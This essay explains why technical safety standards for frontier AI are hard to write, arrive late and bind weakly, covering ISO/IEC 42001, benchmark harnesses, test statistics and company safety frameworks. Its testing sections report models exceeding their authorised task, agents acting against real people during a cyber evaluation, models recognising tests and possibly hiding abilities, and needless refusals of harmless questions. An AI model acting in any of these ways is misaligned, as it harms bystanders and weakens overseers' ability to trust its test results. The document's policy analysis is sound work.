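# Technical safety standards for AI: why they are hard to write, arrive late and bind weakly across countries

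## What technical safety standards for AI are and who writes them

Technical safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that set out how organisations should build, test and manage AI systems to prevent harm. Committees of engineers, company staff, officials and academics write them, mostly within organisations that have for decades standardised products such as shipping containers and electrical equipment. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but governments still rely on them because legislators can require an AI system to be robust and leave specialists to work out how to measure robustness.

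Much of the recent interest in standards concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Many people in AI policy hope these standards will fill in the details of national laws and one day serve as a basis for agreements between countries.

### Standards and the documents around them

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, the general vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2004). Under this definition, a standard sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, and it needs both consensus among the parties and the approval of a recognised body. Consensus means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a point of substance. This does not require unanimity, but it is still hard to reach where experts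 disagree about the basics.

Some scholars use the word "standard" more broadly, for influential rules from any expert body, including business consortia. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, based on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, keeps to the narrow sense because the broad one covers too many kinds of document to analyse together. The narrow sense also makes it easier to tell which documents are not standards.

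Compliance with a technical standard is voluntary unless legislators or regulators make the standard the technical basis of a rule, as Büthe (2010) points out in *Standards for Global Markets*. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, is a standard. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a binding law, and a company that breaks it can face fines.

A technical specification goes into finer detail. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, the glossary of Croatia's standards body, describes it as a document that prescribes technical requirements and, where appropriate, the procedure for checking them. Roberts and Ziosi give the benchmarks of MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as an AI example: a standard might lay out the steps of a model evaluation, and the benchmark would supply the actual test. For a shipping container nobody needs this extra layer,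 because the standard already contains the dimensions and the performance requirements. (The terms overlap a little. A specification can be part of a standard, and ISO also puts the label "technical specification" on documents about matters where experts have not yet reached full agreement.)

A code of practice recommends ways of doing things. For example, the European Commission endorsed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act. Following the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity, a legal advantage that only certain European standards provide.

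The last type of document is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer publishes its own rules for testing its models and for acting when they reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Such a framework may be stricter than any standard, but it meets neither half of the Guide 2 definition because a single company writes it and can rewrite it.

Standards also differ among themselves. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) borrows a scheme that sorts them by purpose:

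- foundational and terminology standards, such as ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts;
- process and management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001;
- measurement standards, such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 on how well a system classifies things;
- product testing and performance standards, which set out how to test a system or how well it must do;
- interface and networking standards, which let systems connect.

### The problems that standards solve

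Rival companies and rival countries need a reason to agree on a common standard. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) sorts these reasons using two distinctions. The first is between two kinds of incentive problem. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from doing the same thing and nobody gains by deviating afterwards. For example, a railway that has adopted its neighbours' gauge has no reason to lay a different one. In a prisoners' dilemma, everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, yet each does better by not showing it, whatever the others do. Pollution is the textbook case. The second distinction is between physical or technological effects that spill over from one party to another and spillovers from public policy.

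This gives four kinds of problem, and Roberts and Ziosi look for each in AI. One is technological interconnection, as in the railway example. There has been little demand for it in AI because one company's model seldom has to work with another's, though ISO and IEC do have a standard on moving between cloud services. Another is making transactions easier, which standard contracts and procedures do by sparing the parties some bargaining. The few examples in AI come from the open-source community, where developers share models and datasets under ready-made "responsible AI" licences.

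Most work on AI standards concerns the two remaining problems. A physical externality arises when one actor's conduct directly harms another. The term also covers direct harms that aren't physical, such as those from a biased hiring tool. Standards on functional safety and information security address this problem. A policy externality arises when one country's rules affect people or firms in another, as when a company follows EU rules outside the EU because running two sets of procedures costs more. A common standard can let a firm satisfy several regulators at once. Many AI standards are meant both to reduce harm and to keep national rules compatible.

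Companies adopt interconnection standards with little prompting because products that can't connect to others are hard to sell. A developer that skips an expensive safety test, by contrast, saves money and still has a product that works for the buyer. Roberts and Ziosi find that companies usually need pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their reputation, to adopt standards against physical externalities. Their interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent from standards committees, and suggested that such companies have little reason to learn the procedures when their products don't depend on the result. Policy externalities seem to be a mixed case, because countries gain from sharing one standard but each wants that standard to be its own.

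### The bodies that write them

The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint committee on information technology. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and ISO lists the American body, ANSI, as the committee's secretariat. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) lists 33 participating and 17 observing countries; Roberts and Ziosi later counted 45 and 25. Companies have no vote, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology firms place experts in several national committees and so influence more than one vote.

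The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, writes AI standards that mostly cover the use of AI in networks. Critics have accused it of loose procedures and politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have left. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with its own standards arm. Its participants are disproportionately based in the United States. Its AI standards include IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias.

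Europe's main committee for AI standards is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. At the European Commission's request, it drafts harmonised standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not take part in the drafting.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and writes "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can take up and develop. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates advanced models and works with industry on voluntary standards. China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, drafts standards on the security of generative AI, among other standards. It is unrelated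 to ISO/TC 260, a human resource management committee that is one of SC 42's liaison committees. China also takes part in SC 42, where it led one of the five working groups in 2021.

### One project from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not how a product performs. It went through the usual development stages, which ISO's *stage codes* number in tens, starting with 10 for a proposal. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds broadly the same sequence at ITU and IEEE.

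At the proposal stage, national bodies have about three months to vote on whether the document is needed, and ISO rules require enough of its supporters to nominate experts to work on it. SC 42 approved the proposal for 42001 on 26 August 2020, assigned the project to its working group on foundational standards and appointed an editor from Canada. In the preparatory stage (20), the working group writes a working draft. In the committee stage (30), the members of the subcommittee comment on a fuller text. 42001 had reached this stage by September 2021.

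At the enquiry stage (40), national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on a draft international standard, and some invite public comments. The AI Standards Hub, a British website, posted a last call for comments on 42001, apparently at the end of 2022. The approval vote on the final draft ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the text that ISO/IEC (2023) circulated. The standard came out that December, and ISO (2023) sells the 51-page document for 225 Swiss francs.

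This took almost forty months from project approval to publication, slightly longer than the 18 to 36 months that Roberts and Ziosi give for ISO standards. Adoption elsewhere took longer still. European bodies can adopt an international text in full, and the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2026), published its copy of the European version in May 2026. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they may start sooner.

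### Checking whether someone follows a standard

Conformity assessment means checking a product or an organisation against a standard. The cheapest form is self-declaration, in which a company checks itself and announces the result. A customer may send its own auditors instead. In certification, an independent body carries out the audit and states in writing that the standard is met. In accreditation, an authority, usually a national one, examines whether a certification body is competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates.

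ISO describes its 42001 standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". An auditor certifying a developer against it can therefore confirm that the developer has a policy, assesses risks and reviews its own work. A developer with orderly procedures and poor judgement could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

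Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also pointed out that developers keep changing language models, so a certificate for the model itself may lose its value shortly after an auditor signs it. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed SC 42's requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems as published, while its guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems themselves was still a draft.

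### Three gaps and an argument

People who call AI standards inadequate may mean different things. One complaint is that the published standards lack a requirement someone needs. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is in use, but it prescribes no test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon.

Late arrival is a separate fault, in which a committee has agreed that a document is needed but has not finished it. Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the June 2026 catalogue, SC 42's specification on red teaming was a registered project with no working draft yet out for study. A specification on assessing the reliability of AI systems was only one step further along, although ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) had requested the opening ballot in October 2024.

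Even a finished and sensible standard can bind weakly. It may be voluntary, compliance may go unchecked, or other countries may not recognize the check. ISO/IEC 42001 binds weakly in Europe. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. A 42001 certificate may reflect useful work, but it does not show that the company complies with the Act.

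The remedies differ too. A faster committee is no help if no one knows what to write, and a legal duty to follow a standard adds little if the text leaves out the danger. Taken together, though, the gaps suggest an argument about what countries can build on standards:

1. Safety requirements for frontier AI are hard to specify.
2. Standards for it therefore arrive late or stay general.
3. The standards that do exist bind weakly, above all across borders.
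4. So international coordination on AI safety cannot yet rest on them.

Some of these steps are more secure than others. Roberts and Ziosi would accept much of the second but deny that generality is a failing. They want standards bodies to keep to well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" testing methods to consortia and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models. If that division of labour works, a general standard with a good specification beneath it might be enough. The third step needs its own evidence because it does not follow from the other two. Even a vague standard binds firmly once a law refers to it, and precision alone may not make a standard binding. The conclusion depends largely on what an agreement would use standards for. Countries need much less from standards if they want a shared vocabulary than if they intend to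 accept one another's test results.

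## Why AI safety is hard to turn into a testable requirement

A requirement is testable if someone outside the company can check a product against it and reach a verdict that other outsiders would share. For a safety requirement, this takes five things:

1. a defined property, so that everyone measures the same thing;
2. a test method;
3. a threshold that separates a pass from a fail;
4. results that other people can reproduce;
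5. evidence that the test predicts harm in use.

A shipping container meets all five. Containers travel in tall stacks, so the bottom one must be able to carry the rest. To test this, a laboratory applies a set load to a container's corner posts, and the container passes if it has no lasting damage. Another laboratory testing another container of the same design should get the same result. The test also predicts how the container will perform at sea, because steel bears weight the same way there as on land and engineers can calculate the load that waves add.

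Each of these conditions is hard to meet for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Much of the difficulty with the first four is ordinary, and more money and more careful test-writing would reduce it, but the fifth is harder to meet.

### Defining the property

"Safe" is too broad to measure, so the people writing a standard have to choose something narrower, such as whether a model refuses to help with weapons or stays within the task a user gives it. They then have to decide what counts as a failure, which isn't obvious.

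*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It counted an answer blocked by a provider's safety filter as a failure, since a model should not refuse a harmless question. Filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts, which lowered its score on the study's strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%.

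A test that consists of requests for weapons would count every refusal as a success, and a model that refused everything would get full marks even though it was useless. So a sensible standard would also limit refusals of harmless requests. Someone would then have to decide how many needless refusals to accept for each harmful answer stopped.

General capability is no easier to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, disagree about whether perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a good indicator of it.

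### Choosing a test method

Testing a language model on a long task requires software called a harness, which gives the model the task, carries out its actions and determines what information it keeps from one step to the next. The choice of harness can greatly change the model's score.

The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. It measures ability, not safety, but many tests for dangerous abilities also have an agent work through a task in many steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the model's scores under two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the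 model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The effort setting alone moves the score by 24 points with the standard harness but hardly matters with the adapter. The gap persisted in the next version. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it in November 2026.

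People disagree about which score describes the model. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once the harness retained its reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, accordingly gave the 99.9% figure. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) instead credits the harness for that score. Both scores are accurate. A common harness allows fairer comparison between companies, but the adapter is probably closer to how a well-informed customer would run this model.

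Suppose a safety standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a test of hacking ability. With a gap like the one above, the choice of harness would determine whether the requirement applied, and a developer could avoid it by testing with the weaker harness. The standard could instead require developers to test dangerous abilities with the strongest setup that a criminal could build, but nobody knows what that is on the day of the test, and someone may build a better one after the model's release.

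The questions themselves can also be faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. The paper selected questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate for the whole exam may differ. Easy questions need nearly as much care. Kelly and colleagues started their final audit with 251 groups of questions that people could solve, and threw out 115 because of ambiguities, wrong answer keys and similar flaws.

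### Setting a threshold

Suppose that a standard allows at most one harmful answer in 10,000 relevant requests. How much testing would show that a model meets it?

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

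The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Statisticians call it the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in all if one failure occurs.

That would be a strong result, but it might still not be good enough. A service that handles a million relevant requests a day could fail about 100 times daily and stay within the limit. To show that failures happen no more than once a day, a tester would need three million trials without a failure. This is feasible with short prompts that a computer can grade, but not when a chemist has to judge each answer or when each trial is a long agent task. One run of GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $48,000 at the settings in the table.

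The calculation also assumes independent trials, and this assumption causes the most trouble with language models. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants with, for example, different names or layout. It ran every prompt six times on each model. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right (four tries at each of the four prompts in a family) about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Users who happen to avoid those prompts benefit, but a tester gets far less evidence from running 1,000 prompts 30 times each than from running 30,000 different prompts.

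The result also does not carry over to other kinds of input. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together produced 11 failures. A test that omitted the difficult variant would have made these models look much more reliable than they are. Random sampling from real requests would help with ordinary users, but an attacker will keep looking for a prompt that works.

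Even with plenty of data, someone has to choose the threshold. The top five models in the study were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but when Kelly and colleagues required all 16 answers in a family to be correct, the average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The measure is deliberately strict, so a model that gets one prompt right in five of six tries and never misses the other three scores only a third of the marks for that family. Small differences between models therefore grow. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

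Whether a model meets a standard can depend on which of these scores the standard uses. People who worked without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the leading models would pass a requirement to match human accuracy on a single try, but none would pass a requirement to be right every time. Nobody measured how consistent the people were, so it is hard to judge whether the second requirement is reasonable. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the design stage, so the scores describe known weak spots and do not give a failure rate for everyday use.

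### Thresholds that depend on values

Sometimes the measurement is easy and the only difficulty is agreeing on the threshold. In the United States, the four-fifths rule treats a selection process as possibly discriminatory if a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If an AI hiring tool shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.70 and the tool fails. If it shortlisted 40 of the women, the ratio would be 0.80 and it would pass. Any two auditors with the same list of applicants would reach the same result.

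It would be hard to write a clearer requirement, but one expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that the United Kingdom's equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard based on the rule there. This is one person's view and not a court ruling, but it illustrates a problem for international committees. The more exact a threshold is, the more likely it is to conflict with some member's law, and a committee that works by consensus can most easily reach agreement by leaving the number out.

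Drafters can also reach agreement by redefining the subject. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. This gives engineers something to measure but does not help a company decide whether an accurate model that reproduces an unfair pattern in society is acceptable.

Language models are harder to test for bias because they mostly produce text rather than decisions. An auditor can compute a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women, but there is no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that gives them subtly different career advice.

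### Reproducing the result

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, but testers can handle this random variation with repeated runs and a margin of error. Settings matter more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam* at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, so a laboratory that tried to repeat the result without knowing the setting could be off by a factor of almost two.

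Sometimes a model is withdrawn before outside testers can finish evaluating it. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help calibrate their questions in the summer of 2026, but had to leave it out of the main evaluation because Google had by then retired it and was sending its requests to a newer model. A container manufacturer can store a sample for as long as a regulator wants, but an outside tester who reaches a model over the internet depends on the developer to keep the old version running.

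Making a test reproducible also conflicts with protecting it. If the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores will become much less meaningful. The researchers therefore published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private. This seems a sensible compromise, as the public set ranks models almost the same way as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.97). But an outsider who doubts a particular score still cannot check most of the questions behind it. The stacking test for a container does not have this problem, because knowing the load in advance only helps the manufacturer build a stronger container.

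Finally, a testable requirement needs someone who can repeat the test. AI safety institutes have run joint tests, but many governments have little capacity to run their own. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions.

### Predicting harm in use

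Unlike a shipping container, a language model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can weaken the link between test results and later behaviour. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a pass is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's published account of its safety testing, noted more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in real use, but the test score alone does not show whether it will.

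One way to connect tests with real harm is to base them on incidents. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

The 48% is strong evidence, because a model has no obvious reason to misbehave more in a test than outside it. The 0% is weaker evidence, because the newer model may have learned to respect limits or may have become better at spotting this sort of trap. By the rule of three, even 300 clean trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. In tests of good conduct, a fail is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score may be misleading, since a model that recognises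 the test could hide what it can do.

Making tests more realistic can also put people outside the test at risk. In a cyber evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents then took action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began to monitor evaluations as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing. These precautions seem prudent to me, but tighter controls also make a test less like a real attack.

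Tests before release may miss some relevant properties of an AI system because, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, these may appear only after deployment, depending on where people use the system and how they interact with it. If so, developers need to monitor their models in use and intervene when something goes wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques for doing this as new, with poorly understood limits.

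This fallback is also becoming less dependable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to describe how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December the institute had data from its own testing of frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

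### Testing without a threshold

A standards expert could fairly reply that this asks too much of a standard, which can specify how to run a test and report the result without saying what result is good enough. Measurement standards already work this way, and the approach suits a field in which people agree on little else. AISI seems to have something similar in mind. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and states that AISI does not seek to mandate requirements.

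A reporting standard for agent tests could solve a good part of the problem by obliging developers to name the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts, and to publish results for a common harness alongside their own. Nobody would then have to argue about whether 62.7% or 99.9% was the true score. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that such reporting is practical. Its tables include margins of error and results at different effort levels. They also give scores with refusals counted either way, so a reader who thinks refusals are harmless can use the higher figure.

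The approach could also let countries that disagree about fairness use the same test report. For a hiring tool, a standard could require the report to give the selection rate for each group, without saying how far the rates may differ. An American employer could then compare the rates with the four-fifths rule, and a British one could ask a lawyer what British law requires.

A standard that sets how to test a model and report the results, but sets no pass mark, doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A developer could publish terrible results in the correct format and comply in full, so a regulator, a customer or an insurer would still have to decide what to do about them. The committee writing the standard also still has to make some of the disputed choices. It picks the test harness, the questions and the definition of a failure, which have a large influence on which developers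 look safe.

The fifth condition remains the main difficulty. A standard could require developers to report signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, and to compare test results with incidents after release. Over several years, this might show which tests to trust. The comparison should work reasonably well for frequent, visible failures such as biased shortlists or wrong answers. But rare catastrophes would provide few incidents to learn from, and waiting for more is not an acceptable way to validate a test. So far, standards bodies have mostly avoided the problem by writing management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

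## What published AI standards require and what they leave out

A management-system standard governs how a developer makes and records its choices, but the developer decides which risks matter, how to test for them and what result is good enough. Most of the main AI standards work this way, though the newest European one goes further.

### What the main standards require

ISO/IEC 42001 requires management to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide enough staff and money. The organisation must then assess the risks of its AI work and the possible effects on people, choose measures to reduce the risks, and keep records. It must also audit itself at intervals and correct any faults. An annex lists controls, such as procedures for managing data. The organisation picks the ones it needs and justifies leaving out the rest.

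Much of this structure is not specific to AI. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that ISO's management-system standards share clause titles and vocabulary. A company that already follows ISO 9001, the general quality standard, can therefore add 42001 without starting again.

ISO/IEC 23894 covers only risk management, and because it is guidance, a company can follow it but can't be certified for doing so. It applies ISO 31000, a general standard on risk, to AI. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, the team would first list the ways it could hurt someone (risk identification) and work out how likely and serious each one is (risk analysis). They would then compare the results with the level of risk the company has decided to accept (risk evaluation) and, if necessary, change or withdraw the product (risk treatment).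 According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), organisations are advised in the guidance to consider how they will measure likelihood and consequences, and how several risks might combine. They decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

EN 18286:2026 is for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act's rules on quality management. In ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), instead defines quality as meeting legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that pleases employers but illegally disadvantages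 some applicants would have a quality problem.

The European standard also requires work on each AI system. According to CMS's account of the draft, a provider must turn its legal duties into verifiable requirements and write a test plan with acceptance criteria and reproducible conditions. It must also finish validation before the system goes on sale, control later changes and monitor the system in use. This is much closer to a testable requirement than anything in 42001, but the provider still writes the acceptance criteria. More detailed European standards on risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity are meant to help with those criteria. They were still drafts in July 2026, when *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) described how they would fit together.

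### One developer's certificate

Suppose a developer called Alder sells access to a language model, Alder-1, and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because a large customer has asked for one.

Alder first decides what the certificate will cover. A management system can apply to just part of a company, so Alder includes the division that sells Alder-1 and leaves out the research group that is training Alder-2.

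Alder's managers then list the risks, including that the model might give a novice extra help in making a biological weapon. They decide that Alder may release a model if a panel of its own scientists rates this extra help as "moderate" or lower. The standard requires Alder to have criteria for acceptable risk, but Alder chooses them.

The scientists test the model for two weeks and disagree about the results. After a long meeting, they settle on "moderate". Alder adds a filter for dangerous biology questions, a vice-president signs the form, and Alder-1 goes on sale.

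Auditors from an independent certification body now examine Alder. Such audits normally have two stages. The auditors first read Alder's policies and procedures, then interview staff and check a sample of records. They find an undated risk assessment and two engineers who missed their training. Alder corrects both faults and gets its certificate. The auditors could also have objected if Alder had skipped its own test or put nobody with a biology background on the panel. But they had no basis for rejecting the biology result, because the standard contains no figure to compare it with.

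Certificates of this kind usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year. If Alder starts selling Alder-2 five months after it is certified, the certificate is still valid, and the auditors may not see the new model's risk assessment until their next visit.

The certificate is therefore evidence that the division that sells Alder-1 has a procedure for managing AI risks and, judging by a sample of its records, follows it. It is not evidence that Alder-1 is safe, or even that it passed a biology test other experts would accept. A customer who wants evidence of either should ask for the test report. The certificate is still useful, because a company with nobody responsible for risk, or no record of why it released a model, should fail the audit.

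EN 18286 would require more if Alder used its model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Alder would have to list the tool among the systems covered and keep evidence specific to it. The standard loses much of this extra force when applied to a general chatbot that does not count as high-risk. Naderi and colleagues, who work for the British standards and certification company BSI, estimate that an auditor could still fully assess about 47% of the clauses for such a provider, while another 37% would need reinterpretation. The remaining 16% would lose their content, including the clauses on technical documentation and monitoring after sale, which are among those that an outsider worried about a frontier model would most want to keep.

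### How company frameworks compare

Many frontier developers already have rules about biological weapons and similar dangers in their frontier safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They chose these five frameworks as among the most established and did not rank their quality. They mainly used ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, supplemented by a general guide on safety (ISO/IEC Guide 51) and a standard for medical devices (ISO 14971). They left ISO/IEC 42001 out of the main comparison because risk management is only one part of it.

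The method, a close reading of the documents under six headings, shows what companies have written down, which may be more or less than they do internally.

| Element | Risk management standards | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Top management is accountable and a separate body oversees it | A named officer or committee decides; some frameworks add incident reporting and outside testing |
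| Risk criteria | Likelihood and consequences, with a method for measuring them | Capability thresholds, mostly in words |
| Identification | A procedure for finding risks from many sources | Usually a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Analysis | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of risk | Mainly model evaluations, with early signs that trigger deeper tests |
| Evaluation | Comparison with the criteria, before and after safeguards | Results tied to decisions, such as whether to release a model |
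| Treatment | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk | Specific safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release |

The frameworks are much more useful than the standards to someone who must soon decide what to do with a particular model. Meta's, for example, links its thresholds to three options, which are to stop development, withhold the model or release it. Some frameworks also have testers give a model extra software tools, so that the test reflects what people could build with it. The researchers had not seen this practice in AI risk management standards, which also rarely mention stress tests by outsiders.

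The standards are stronger on the reasoning behind a decision. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use it and what protections exist. If two models are equally good at designing pathogens, but one is available only to 50 vetted laboratories and anyone can download the other, both would cross the same threshold even though the second is surely more dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often do not explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. It is also unclear whether the same level means the same amount of risk in different areas, such as weapons and automated AI research.

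They contrast this with aviation, where the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because aircraft engineers can calculate such a rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Showing a rate below one per billion hours by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. Nobody can yet break a language model down into parts with known failure rates, so verbal thresholds may be the best developers can do for now. Developers could still explain why they chose their thresholds, but Ziosi and colleagues found little such explanation. Anthropic was one of the more open companies, explaining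 that it loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

The lack of explanation matters more because each company writes its own framework. If Alder changed "moderate" to "high" in its release rule, outsiders would want to know whether it did so because it had learned something about biology or because it wanted to ship a product. Without a published rationale for the original threshold, they would have little to check the change against.

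A fixed list of dangers has a similar weakness. It focuses attention on the worst known risks, but a company may miss a risk that is not on the list. The broader search that a standard requires could find that risk, at least if the people searching know what to look for. Meta's framework partly does this through workshops and threat modelling, in which experts work through how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe.

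Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two approaches, which seems right. Some of this work is already happening outside standards bodies. For instance, they noted that there was little guidance on how companies with different structures should divide responsibility for frontier risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires providers to assign four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A year after the comparison came out, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, provided a legal analysis of these roles and a detailed checklist.

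### What is still missing

No adopted international standard sets a capability threshold for frontier models. A general ISO/IEC specification on evaluating AI quality leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because they vary with the system, according to the AI Standards Hub entry. That is reasonable for a document that has to cover every kind of AI system. It is a less convincing reason to leave out a threshold for help with biological weapons, since the question of whether a model can give such help arises for every frontier model.

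The United States has begun with measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft for public comment on 24 November. "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using a model, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI. CAISI has accordingly become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

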